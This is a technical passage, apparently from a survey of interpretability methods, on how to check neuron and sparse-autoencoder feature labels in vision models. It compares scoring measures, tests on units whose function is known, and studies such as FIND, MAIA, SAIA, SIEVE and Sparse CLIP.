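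| Measure | Random half | Largest subclass | Random doubling | Smallest broader category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| IoU | 96.8% | 91.6% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| MAD | 58.4% | 51.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Recall | 96.3% | 92.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AUC | 99.2% | 97.1% | 17.5% | 52.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99.5% | 97.4% | 0.0% | 64.5% |

They call the results essentially identical to those with random changes. The same measures pass, but not every figure matches. Balanced accuracy's result rose from 0% to 64.5%, probably because many WordNet categories more than double the number of labels. In a separate check on random labels, tripling the labels instead of doubling them raised that measure's result from 24% to 64%. The random test may therefore exaggerate how badly some failing measures handle very broad descriptions, though those measures still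 fall short of 90%.

Some real mistakes fit neither test because the label is both too general and too specific. If a unit responds to flying birds and aeroplanes, the label "bird" wrongly includes perched birds and omits aeroplanes. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most failures of real descriptions result from one of these two faults. They did not test labels with both, but a measure that does not detect one of the faults would presumably underestimate how bad such a label is.

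### Passing is necessary but not sufficient

The researchers present the tests as a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes both, but it changes if every activation rises by the same amount. In the rare-concept example, adding 1 to every activation makes the unit output 2 on 50 images and 1 on the other 49,950. The cosine similarity of the correct description then drops from 1 to 0.06, while that of "an image", which fits everything, rises to 0.9995. The correlation of the correct description stays at 1.

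This change gives no information about which images the unit detects, and the next layer of the network could cancel it by adjusting a constant. Yet in a test on units with known concepts, cosine similarity's score for distinguishing correct and incorrect descriptions fell from 0.90 to 0.04 after the same change. (The accompanying text instead gives a drop from 99.07% to 0.93%.) The other measures' scores did not change. In a 2025 workshop poster, Oikarinen and colleagues leave cosine similarity out and recommend correlation, AUPRC, F1 and IoU.

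Even these recommended measures can disagree about which of two descriptions is better. Suppose the bus neuron outputs 5 on 15 photographs of school buses, 1 on 35 photographs of other buses, and 0 on the remaining 49,950 images. The correlation is 0.96 for "school bus" and 0.77 for "bus". If all 50 bus images count as activating, IoU is 0.30 for "school bus" and 1 for "bus".

The bus neuron responds five times as strongly to school buses as to other buses. Correlation gives more weight to the strongest responses, while IoU counts every activating image equally. The weighted description "4 × school bus + 1 × bus" would predict the activations exactly, since every school bus is also a bus. Random deletion can't reveal this difference between the scores, because it removes strongly and weakly activating images at the same rate. Removing real subclasses could reveal it, but the 400 units in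 the WordNet check represented whole categories, so they probably responded about equally to each member.

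## Tests on units whose function is known in advance

When a top-image rating and a generation score disagree about a hidden neuron, it is hard to tell which is wrong because nobody knows the correct description. If researchers know in advance what a unit computes, they can check both against that known function.

Researchers know a unit's function in advance in three situations. Training may give the unit its function, as with the output neurons of a classifier, each of which has to detect one class. Researchers may also build an artificial unit that follows a rule they chose, or make a whole model depend on some attribute, for example by making a bus detector respond fully only to red buses. Most studies use such units to test description methods, but the units can also be used to test the checks that score descriptions, since a sound check should give the correct description the highest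 score.

### Output neurons and their class names

In 2022, Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the 1,000 output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The correct description of each neuron is the name of its class. CLIP-Dissect had those 1,000 names as candidates and used the ImageNet validation images as the probe dataset. It picked the exact name for 95% of the neurons, compared with 0.1% expected from random choice.

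The comparison between CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection used a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, because 267 of its 365 class names are also concepts in Broden, the labelled dataset that Network Dissection depends on. CLIP-Dissect correctly described the units for 58% of these classes and Network Dissection 44%, although only Network Dissection uses Broden's labels.

MILAN writes free text and would rarely produce the exact class name, so the researchers measured how similar each description was to the class name, using two text embedding models. On the ImageNet network, CLIP-Dissect (choosing from 20,000 common words) scored highest with both models. The order of Network Dissection and MILAN depended on the embedding model, even though the correct answers were known. One model put Network Dissection slightly ahead, at 0.295 against 0.279, and the other put MILAN ahead, at 0.708 against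 0.693.

The 95% also depends on the formula that matches concepts to activations. With the same images and names, three other formulas scored 90%, 87% and 16%. Oikarinen and Weng chose the settings for the 87% formula that worked best on this same layer, so its test was not entirely independent of the tuning.

An experiment with CLIP-Dissect shows how knowing a neuron's function can expose a mistaken human judgment. The experiment used CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures that includes no dogs or birds, in place of the original probe images. CLIP-Dissect still named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It correctly labelled two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A rater who saw those pictures would have rejected the word "heron", and only the class name could have shown that the rater was wrong.

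### Scoring every unit against every description

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known functions to compare the measures. They scored every unit against every description in a list that included the correct one for each unit. With 1,000 units and 1,000 descriptions, there are a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. A good measure should give those 1,000 the highest scores.

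To express this as one number, they sort all the pairs by score and compute the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision here is the share of pairs above a cut-off that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct pairs that lie above it. The usual way to compute the area is to go down the list and, at each correct pair, note what share of the pairs so far are correct. The result is the average of those shares:

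$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\frac{j}{n_j}$$

where R is the number of correct pairs and nⱼ is the position of the j-th correct pair in the list. A perfect ordering gives 1. Random scores give about the share of pairs that are correct, which is 0.001 in this example.

A hypothetical case with three neurons and three descriptions shows the calculation.

| Neuron | Score for "dog" | Score for "cat" | Score for "bus" |
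|---|---|---|---|
| Dog neuron | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Cat neuron | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Bus neuron | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

Each neuron scores highest with its correct description, so an accuracy test like CLIP-Dissect's would give 100%. In the combined list, however, the correct pairs come first, second and fourth, because the cat neuron's incorrect pairing with "dog" scores 0.40, above the bus neuron's correct pairing at 0.35. The average precision is therefore (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.92. A measure can get a perfect result only if its scores are also comparable across units, which matters to anyone who wants to say that all descriptions above some score are reliable.

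The test is strict when there are many wrong pairs. In the example with a million pairs, if 0.1% of the wrong pairs (999 pairs) scored higher than every correct one, the result would fall to about 0.31.

The researchers averaged the results over ten set-ups, with five models and four datasets, from vision and language. (The caption of their results gives eight, but the average ranks are all multiples of 0.1, as they would be with ten.) Some set-ups used true concept labels and others used a model's estimates. The researchers chose settings such as the activation cut-off on 5% of the units and tested on the rest. The table shows most of the measures, with ranks out of 17.

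| Measure | Average AUPRC over pairs | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.6 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 2.3 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 3.9 |
| F1-score and IoU | 0.81 | 6.7 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 7.1 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 7.9 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 11.0 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.76 | 10.9 |
| MAD | 0.70 | 8.8 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 11.3 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 0.66 | 10.7 |
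| Spearman correlation | 0.09 | 16.2 |

The measures that passed the missing-labels and extra-labels tests take the first four places. Correlation falls from 0.88 to 0.66 when the same formula is applied to a mixture of top-activating and random images. Recall, which a literal top-image rating measures, does almost as badly. It can give a broad but wrong description the same perfect score as the correct one. If even one wrong description tied with the correct one for every unit, about half of the top-scoring pairs would be wrong.

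Precision scores only 0.01 below F1 and IoU, even though it can't detect a description that is too narrow. Most wrong pairs in a test like this match a unit with an unrelated concept, and precision detects those well. It would probably score lower if the list contained many subclasses of each correct description.

Inverse AUC scores only 0.76 in this test, although true class names averaged 0.98 or more in *CoSy*'s own check. That check compared each true name with one random name, while this test compares it with every wrong description on the list, including the names of similar classes. A "husky" neuron also responds more to malamutes than to most photographs, so "malamute" can score close to "husky".

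The test used no crowd workers or image generators. The 0.67 for recall is therefore the result for a rater who makes no mistakes, or for a model used in place of one. It does not include the preference for informative words that helps real raters.

### FIND's artificial functions

Nearly all output neurons have the same kind of function, which is to detect one class, but artificial units can follow more complicated rules. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions built for testing automated description methods. These functions take words, strings or numbers rather than images, but they include three kinds of rule that a vision unit might also follow.

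| Kind of rule | Example from FIND | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Single concept | Words related to plants and botany | Too broad or too narrow a concept |
| Either-or | Words related to winter sports or to plants | Naming only one of the two |
| With an exception | Countries to their capitals, except in Asia | Leaving out the exception |

In FIND, the functions that imitate neurons use a language model called Vicuna, which receives a word and returns 1 if the word relates to the chosen concept and 0 if not. The function's output is p₁ / (p₀ + p₁), where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna assigns to 1 and 0. FIND has 140 of these functions for single concepts and 60 for pairs. Another 75 functions return facts such as a country's capital, and 50 of those have a built-in exception.

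An artificial unit's stated rule is accurate only as far as the underlying model follows it. Schwettmann and colleagues checked this by giving each single-concept function ten words that people had associated with its concept. The average output was 0.85, compared with 0.08 for words associated with other concepts. But the "hiking" function averaged only 0.38 on its own words, and the "art" function averaged 0.46 on unrelated words. For functions like these, a description that names the concept correctly will still predict the output badly.

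An evaluator, a version of Vicuna trained for the task, judges a description by picking which of three examples it fits. One example comes from the function and two come from other functions, so guessing is right a third of the time. If the concept is Greek mythology, the three words might be "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU". The evaluator does this ten times per function. Given the true description, it picked correctly 98% of the time for concepts and nearly always for facts.

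Human judges did the same task for a sample of functions, with three people answering each question. They were right about 97% of the time when given the true descriptions. The judges and the trained evaluator also scored descriptions that GPT-4 wrote. Across functions, the Spearman correlation between the judges' scores and the evaluator's was about 0.9 for both concepts and facts.

That is strong agreement, but people and the program judged from the same examples and were limited in the same way. "Mythology" and even "ancient religion" would lead anyone to pick "Athena" over "skiing" and "GPU", so the test hardly penalises a description for being too broad. It is also lenient towards missed exceptions, because only two of the ten questions concern the exception and a description that omits it can still get the other eight right. Schwettmann and colleagues found that the method missed the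 exception in almost all cases, yet functions with an exception scored slightly higher than those without.

Direct comparison with the true description was no more sensitive. GPT-4 treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same, and rated a description of the capitals function as highly similar to one that added "except in South America". Knowing the correct answer therefore helps only if the comparison includes cases where the right and wrong descriptions lead to different predictions.

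GPT-4's results as a description method also depend on the input it was given. The table gives average scores on the three-way test.

| How GPT-4 got its evidence | Concepts | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing its own inputs from scratch | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Ten given inputs, no experiments | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Ten given inputs, then its own experiments | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Two of the ten given inputs matched the function and eight did not. Without these ten inputs, GPT-4 tended to start with simple words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function for arachnids. Its low score for concepts came largely from this search problem rather than from an inability to describe what it found. Overall, the best version of the agent that chose its own inputs failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

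### MAIA's synthetic vision neurons

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham et al., 2024), which introduced MAIA, extended the use of artificial units to images. Each synthetic neuron uses a detector that looks for whatever its text prompt names. The prompt determines what the neuron responds to, so the correct description of each neuron is known in advance.

The paper finds MAIA's descriptions comparable to those of expert human experimenters, both for the synthetic neurons and across several trained models. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, the evaluation had two parts because only the synthetic neurons had known behaviour against which to judge a description's accuracy. For neurons in trained networks, the researchers instead measured how well each description predicted the neuron's behaviour on new data.

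If MAIA and an expert give the same description of a real neuron, both may have missed the same thing, for instance because both started with the images that activate it most. With a synthetic neuron, comparing their descriptions with the text that defined the neuron would reveal a shared omission.

The detector can still make mistakes. If the text is "dog" and the detector also finds wolves, the neuron responds to both dogs and wolves, and the label "dog" is only nearly true. FIND had the same problem with hiking. The problem is less serious for common objects that the detector finds reliably, but those are also the concepts that most methods name most easily.

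### A conditional unit under three checks

A conditional unit responds to one thing only when another is present. In a hypothetical example, a unit outputs 1 for a bird on a beach and 0 for everything else. Of 10,000 probe images, 400 show birds, 200 show beaches, and 50 show both. In 20 of those 50, the bird is a gull.

The table gives the scores of four descriptions, assuming no mistakes. The rater answers literally and sees ten of the 50 activating images, chosen at random because all 50 activate the unit equally. The simulator recognises every concept. The generator draws birds on beaches as often as they occur among the bird photographs. The generation score is inverse AUC, with ties counted as half.

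| Description | Expected top-image rating | Simulation correlation | Generation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 1 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| beach | 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| bird on a beach | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| gull on a beach | 0.4 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The descriptions "bird" and "beach" both receive the maximum rating, although each leaves out half of the rule. Both have lower generation scores than the correct description, but "gull on a beach" ties with it. Correlation is the only one of the three measures that ranks the correct description above all the others.

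If the label "bird" got a rating of 1 and a generation score of 0.56 on a hidden neuron, the label might be wrong, the generator might have produced poor pictures of birds, or the network might respond badly to synthetic pictures. When the neuron's rule is known, a researcher can also score the correct label, "bird on a beach". If that label scores 1.00, the generated pictures work and the fault was in the label "bird".

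The same comparison can expose a faulty simulator. Suppose the simulator gives "bird on a beach" a high probability for every image of a beach, with or without a bird. The correct description then gets a correlation of 0.50, the same as "beach". On a hidden neuron, that score would look like evidence against the description, but here the description is known to be correct, so the error must be the simulator's.

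Backgrounds that the generator adds can also make the score misleading. The score for "bird" would fall to 0.50 if the generator drew every bird on a branch and rise to 1.00 if it drew every bird at the seaside.

### Models with a planted dependence

Whole models that depend on background or colour can fail in practice. For example, a detector that needs a beach to recognise a bird will fail inland. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 object recognisers with 18 kinds of planted dependence to test whether automated methods can find such faults. Each recogniser has a single output, so it counts as a unit in the sense used here.

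Each recogniser combines two existing models. The first looks for the object, and if it finds none, the recogniser returns a low random number. If it finds the object, the second model checks for the attribute, such as a beach background, a red colour or a wooden material. The recogniser then returns the full detection score if the attribute is present and a reduced score if not. The second model is SigLIP for most attributes and a face classifier for people's age and gender.

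A number α sets the strength of the dependence, but the paper defines it inconsistently. It describes α as the factor that multiplies the score when the attribute is missing, which would make 0.9 a weak dependence, but it treats 0.9 as the strong setting and 0.5 as the weak one. Presumably α is the share of the score that the recogniser loses when the attribute is missing.

The description method tested was SAIA, an agent that extends MAIA by checking its own conclusions. After SAIA proposes a dependence, a language model writes prompts for two sets of pictures that should all show the object, one set with the attribute and one without. If the recogniser's scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA revises its conclusion and tries again, usually for two to four rounds.

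Li and colleagues evaluated the conclusions in two ways. For a predictiveness score, they used 20 generated pictures, ten predicted to score high and ten predicted to score low, and counted how many predictions were correct. They also gave GPT-4 the true dependence and two candidate descriptions and asked it to choose the closer description.

They also gave the true descriptions a predictiveness score, which few evaluations of hidden neurons could do. A true description can miss a perfect score only because of faults in the generated pictures, the high-low threshold or the models that make up the recogniser. Its score is therefore a ceiling for other descriptions, and the gap between that ceiling and 1 measures the error the check itself adds. SAIA's average score approached the ceiling over successive rounds. Both were lower for weak dependences.

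SAIA clearly beat all three rival methods on predictiveness. GPT-4 also preferred SAIA's descriptions, but only in 59% to 62% of comparisons for strong dependences, where 50% would mean no preference. SAIA's own check is very similar to the predictiveness score because both use generated pictures with and without the attribute. GPT-4's comparison with the truth is therefore the more independent result.

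Ten additional recognisers depended on two attributes each. Five responded only when both were present, as in a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and the other five responded when either one was present. The table shows how many of the two attributes each agent found.

| Rule | Agent | Both | One | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes needed | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both attributes needed | MAIA-style, no self-check | 0 | 4 | 1 |
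| Either attribute enough | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Either attribute enough | MAIA-style, no self-check | 0 | 2 | 3 |

SAIA's self-check seems to have helped much more when the recogniser required both attributes than when either was enough. Generation scores are known to miss descriptions that are too narrow, which would explain the difference. If the recogniser requires wooden benches on beaches, the conclusion "wooden benches" is too broad. Pictures of wooden benches in parks will score low, so SAIA will detect that something is missing. If either attribute is enough, "wooden benches" is too narrow, but it will still pass the check because every wooden bench will score high and metal benches in the street will score low. Nothing then prompts SAIA to test other benches on beaches.

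Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the agent probably stops once it has found one attribute. This can't be the whole explanation, because SAIA found neither attribute in three of the five either-or cases. It described the bench recogniser as responding to traditional park benches in natural settings, presumably because such benches are often wooden. Each rule was tested on five recognisers, so a different result on one or two would shrink the gap considerably.

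SAIA's descriptions were less predictive for planted dependences that run against stereotype, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when the wearer is a man. The researchers attribute this to the priors of the language model behind SAIA, but the image generator may also contribute, since it almost always produced a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie. In a separate test, they varied the share of men in the pictures for a tie detector that depended on the wearer being a man. SAIA found the dependence every time but needed more rounds when most pictures showed men, because there were few women for comparison.

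This benchmark would be less suitable for testing SigLIP as a simulator. SigLIP also detects most of the planted attributes, so the simulator and the recognisers would make the same mistakes.

### Whether known units are too easy

All these units are easier to describe than most hidden neurons. Each was trained or built to match a short text, so a short correct description exists. A hidden neuron may respond to several unrelated things at different strengths, and there may be no short text that describes it well. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own benchmark, which they call a test of "necessary, but not sufficient" abilities.

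CLIP-Dissect named 95% of output neurons exactly, but Oikarinen and Weng found its labels a good match for only 65.5% of randomly chosen neurons, even though a label just had to fit some of a neuron's top images. These results suggest a large gap between the two groups, but the figures are not strictly comparable, partly because the candidate labels for the output neurons included every correct answer.

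Success on known units is weak evidence of success on other units, but failure is more informative. If a check gives "bird" a full score when the rule is "bird on a beach", there is no reason to expect it to detect the same kind of omission in a neuron with a more complicated rule. Units that respond to either of two planted attributes are useful for the same reason. Hidden neurons often respond to more than one kind of thing, so a method that finds only one of the two attributes will probably miss some of what they respond to.

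A failure on a known unit should be re-examined if it depends on how the test was set up. GPT-4's score on FIND's concepts rose from 0.56 to 0.89 when it had ten inputs to start from, and most methods for describing neurons start from example images. The rarity of the concept also matters. Each output neuron of an ImageNet classifier has to detect a class that makes up one image in a thousand, and measures such as inverse AUC may do better on a hidden neuron that responds to a tenth of all images.

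Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models without planted dependences. They tested its conclusions on generated pictures and then on photographs, and report that all the dependences held up, though their sizes changed. In generated pictures, the object detector YOLOv8 scored pedestrians at 0.54 with the feature SAIA had identified and 0.33 without it. In photographs, the scores were 0.49 and 0.07. For wine glasses in CLIP, the gap shrank from 0.06 in generated pictures to 0.01 in photographs. If the dependences had been planted, their true strengths would have been known, and Li and colleagues could have seen which set of images was misleading.

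## Convincing labels that fail quantitative checks

Most units have no planted function to check a label against, so a wrong label can go unnoticed if it fits the images people look at. Such labels go wrong in four main ways. The examples below come from real neurons, but some of the labels are simplified, and nobody knows the neurons' true functions for certain.

| Fault | Label | What the neuron seems to respond to | Images that expose the fault |
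|---|---|---|---|
| Too general | dog | Short, dense coats | Long-haired dogs |
| Too specific | brush | Bristles of various colours | Bristles on anything else |
| One meaning of several | military aircraft | Military ships and aircraft, and bald eagles | Bald eagles |
| True only of the strongest activations | snow and skiing | Snow and skiing strongly, dog-like animals less strongly | Images from the middle of the activation range |

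*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the coat and bristle neurons. If its descriptions are right, "dog" passes a top-image rating because the top images show short-haired dogs, which all fit the label. A generation score can catch this mistake if the generator also produces images of long-haired dogs. It can't catch the mistake in "brush", because every picture of a brush contains bristles. For that label, a researcher needs images that activate the neuron but show no brush, which means measuring recall over the whole range of activations.

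In a vision transformer that Oikarinen and Weng examined, one neuron responds to both military craft and bald eagles. Pictures of fighter jets would activate it, so the label "military aircraft" would get a good generation score even though it leaves out the eagles. People rating the label against the neuron's top images would notice the omission only if those images included eagles.

Oikarinen and Weng divided neuron 136's range of activations into eight equal bands and counted the classes in each, which is how they found the dog-like animals that activate it less strongly. Their chart of neuron 140 shows birds at every activation level, but the kinds of bird differ between levels, so a label that named only the birds at the highest level would be too specific. Simulation over a whole dataset can detect such omissions in either neuron's label, and so can having people mark images from every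 band.

Single-phrase labels probably omit something for most neurons in some networks. When Oikarinen and Weng let their method add a concept only if it clearly improved the predictions, it used between four and five concepts per neuron in the last block of ResNet-50 but fewer than two for vision transformers. They suggest that transformer neurons tend to be either very clear or very hard to interpret, and that both kinds end up with short descriptions. These counts may overstate the number of separate meanings, because the method can combine "dog" and "pet" to approximate a single idea missing from its concept list.

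### How much the top images matter

Omitting weaker activations would be harmless if they had no effect on the network. To test this, Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how the network's predictions changed on the ImageNet validation images. They define a neuron's impact on an image as the average of two effects, one on accuracy and one on loss (a measure of prediction error), each taken as a fraction of the network's total. With the images sorted from the highest activation to the lowest, the share of impact in the top fraction β is

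$$\text{TI}(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N}|I_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|I_i|}$$

where Iᵢ is the impact on image i and N is the number of images. If every image mattered equally, this share would equal β. The table gives averages over neurons. Its last column divides the share of impact in all layers by the share of images.

| Top images included | Share of images | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, last block | Impact compared with an average image |
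|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.32% | 8.6 times |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 7.6 times |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 14% | 5.1 times |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% | 39% | 3.1 times |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% | 85% | 1.5 times |

The 15 images that MILAN uses carry about 0.25% of the impact, and the top 100 that CLIP-Dissect usually uses carry 1.5%. Each of these images matters far more than an average one, but they are so few that nearly all the impact comes from other images. Even the top 10% of images carry less than a third of it.

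Using zero as the replacement value probably affects these figures. Many neurons have some activation on ordinary images, and later layers adjust to that usual level during training. Setting the neuron to zero removes the usual level as well as any response to a particular subject. Replacing each activation with the neuron's mean would have little effect on images whose activation is already near the mean, so more of the impact would probably come from images with extreme activations. Oikarinen and Weng use the mean as the baseline for their ablation scores. The formula also sums absolute values, so small, meaningless changes on tens of thousands of images can add up to a large total.

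The experiment shows that lower activations affect the output, but not that anyone can describe them. Neuron 136 has a recognisable second subject, but other neurons may respond weakly to a mixture that has no name. Oikarinen and Weng cite Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that people quickly lose track of a neuron's pattern as they try to understand more of its range. Longer descriptions do not always help. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each neuron's range into five parts and described each part separately. Oikarinen and Weng consider the result hard to understand because it has 15 interacting concepts per neuron.

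The figures also don't apply directly to sparse autoencoder features. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing on an image where it is already zero. If a feature is active on only 100 of 50,000 images, all of its impact comes from those 100 images.

### High scores with low F1

Huang and colleagues (2023) found low F1-scores for some highly scored descriptions of language-model neurons, which is the clearest evidence that an overly general label can score highly. The two scores can differ widely, as in the case of a hypothetical vision unit that outputs 1 on 50 of 50,000 images and 0 on the rest, with a label that fits those 50 and 450 others. If a researcher measures the correlation between label and output on 25 activating images and 25 random ones, there is about an 80% chance that the sample includes none of the 450 false positives, in which case the correlation is 1. Over the whole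 dataset, the label's F1-score is 2 × 50 / (50 + 500), or 0.18.

### How often a named concept activates its neuron

Ji and colleagues' labelling method, SIEVE, includes a test of whether a named concept activates the neuron. It first selects neurons that respond much more strongly to some images than to most, keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times their median. It then crops each neuron's top 20 images to the regions that activate it, groups similar crops, and uses CLIP to pick two concepts for each group.

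The last step checks those concepts. An image generator draws pictures of each one, and the researchers measure the activation rate, which is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probe images do. This is a form of precision with a strict cut-off. For neuron 162 of a ResNet-18, the high-activation images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", but the activation rate was 0.98 for pictures of the coat and only 0.26 for pictures of the beards.

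The table gives average activation rates for neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. The WWW method, like FALCON, uses CLIP to match images with text.

| Method | Average activation rate |
|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 45% |
| MILAN | 46% |
| FALCON | 46% |
| WWW | 50% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 51% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 58% |
| SIEVE without its final check | 73% |
| SIEVE | 86% |

For the six older methods, only about half of the generated pictures of a named concept activated the neuron strongly. That is still much better than random labels, which would average about 1% if generated pictures behaved like ordinary photographs. The 50% average could mean that half of the labels fail completely or that every label works on half of its pictures.

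SIEVE's 86% partly reflects how Ji and colleagues calculate it. They discard concepts whose activation rate is below the average and average the rest, which raises the figure whenever the rates differ. If three concepts scored 0.2, 0.6 and 1, the average would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 even though no label had improved. The 73% is therefore fairer to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 58%. Some of the remaining gap may come from SIEVE's first step, which removes neurons that are hard to label.

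The strict cut-off also lowers the scores of correct labels for common things. The ImageNet validation set has 5,900 dog photographs (50 for each of 118 breeds), but the top 1% of the set is only 500 images. If a neuron responded equally to every dog, at most 8.5% of the dog photographs could be in that top 1%. The correct label "dog" could then get a very low activation rate, at least on photographs. A higher rate for "short dense coat" than for "dog" therefore does not prove that the neuron ignores other dogs.

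Some labels may fail because the image generator draws the wrong thing. A model asked for "small round beards" may well draw bearded men, even if the phrase was meant to describe a dog's muzzle. Ji and colleagues also tested a network trained on satellite images, which look quite different from the generator's pictures. SIEVE's activation rate fell from 84% on a network trained on everyday scenes to 75% on the satellite network, and CLIP-Dissect's fell from 57% to 43%. Ji and colleagues attribute the decline to both worse labels and less suitable test pictures.

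Other neurons may have nothing to describe. Oikarinen and Weng found that 5% to 7% of the neurons they examined in two vision transformers never activated above 0.01 on the probe images. In a third transformer, every neuron in the last block was dead by this measure, and deleting the block did not change the network's accuracy. A method that always picks the best match from a list of concepts will label these neurons too, and a reader cannot tell from a single word such as "lizard" that the match is meaningless.

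### How researchers label sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of features, so researchers usually have a model label them from their top images. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used GPT-5.5 to label features in a system that detects images unlike those a classifier was trained on. For each feature, they collected the 25 training images that activated it most and asked GPT-5.5 to describe in one sentence what the feature responds to. (A figure caption gives the number as nine, which matches the three-by-three grids in the published prompt.) The prompt's example answers include "white and brown dogs".

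They did not test these labels against the features' activations on other images. Each autoencoder for their vision transformer has 2,048 features, and at the layers with the sparsest setting, up to 128 can be active on any image. The average feature can therefore be active on about 6% of images, or 80,000 of the roughly 1.28 million in the ImageNet training set. The top 25 images are about 0.03% of those 80,000. Features this common are much less specialised than the phrase "sparse feature" suggests, and they could activate more weakly on images of many other subjects.

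Karmacharya and colleagues ran a test that could have revealed wrong labels. They took 200 ordinary images and two sets of 200 unusual ones, found the most active features for each image, and had GPT-5.5 judge whether the features' labels fitted it. GPT-5.5 judged that the labels fitted ordinary images more often. The researchers interpret a mismatch as a sign that an unusual image has activated inappropriate concepts, but it could also mean that the label was wrong and the feature responded as usual.

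The test would also be a lenient check on labels. GPT-5.5 wrote the labels and then judged them, with instructions to reject a label only if it clearly did not fit. The judge saw only labels of strongly active features, so its answers relate to recall at high activations. To measure precision, the researchers would have had to collect images that fit each label and check whether they activated the feature.

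In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) named features without a captioning model. They trained a version of CLIP whose output has 55,296 features, less than 1% of which are active for a typical image. Because texts and images activate the same features, they could run a list of 98,619 words through the model and name each feature after the words that activate it most. They report that the top words match the top images for most features, but they don't give a figure.

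Words chosen this way do activate the feature, which is an advantage over having a captioner describe its top images, but they are only the strongest examples. The feature that Qin and colleagues call "British" responds to images of currency, buildings and food, while its top words are mostly city names. Another responds to both dog roses and rose hips, so either name alone would give only part of its meaning.

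They also found indirect evidence for the names by changing features inside a vision-language model built on Sparse CLIP. For each ImageNet validation image, they switched off the features that the correct class name activated most and boosted those for another class chosen at random. The model's answers shifted from the correct class towards the new one. This shows that words can identify features that have the expected effect on the output, at least on average. The experiment doesn't show whether every image of a dog activates the feature named "dog", or what else activates it.

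### Coherent features and correct labels

A feature is coherent if the images that activate it resemble one another. Coherence makes a feature easier to label but doesn't guarantee that its label is right. Several recent measures test only coherence, and people can easily mistake the results for evidence about labels.

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, propose a monosemanticity score. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs that both activate the feature strongly:

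$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}$$

Here ãₙ is the activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m according to the vision model DINOv2. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights, but that version could not produce scores near 1 for rarely active features, as the paper reports.)

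Pach and colleagues tested whether people agree with the score by showing them two grids, each with the 16 images that most activate one neuron or feature. The 71 participants answered 1,000 questions about which grid's images were more similar and more focused on one thing. Each question got three answers, and the majority choice matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was only 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose to 94% when they differed by more than 0.8.

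These results support the score as a measure of how alike a feature's top images look to people. They provide no evidence about labels, because the participants never saw any. One of the highest-scoring features responds to close-up pictures of koalas, and labelling it "wheelbarrow" would have changed neither the score nor the participants' answers. The study also validates the score only on top images, although the score uses the whole range of activations.

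*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) has the same limit. It replaces human participants with models of perceptual similarity and uses an odd-one-out task to measure how consistent a unit's top inputs look. The paper presents working without written descriptions as an advantage, because it allows tests of features that are hard to put into words. Qin and colleagues evaluate Sparse CLIP with a measure called Clarity, which likewise averages the similarity of the images that activate a feature and ignores the feature's name.

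Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people what they thought features meant. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants, covering sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that activated it, the nine photographs that activated it most, and heatmaps showing where it responded. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image. Others wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

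Participants' clicks scored well above the chance level of 50 for every model, with medians from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images. People therefore understood something about where these features respond. But in every new image, the feature was among the three most important for the model's prediction, so participants never had to recognise that a feature was absent. Someone with too general an idea of the feature could still click in the right place.

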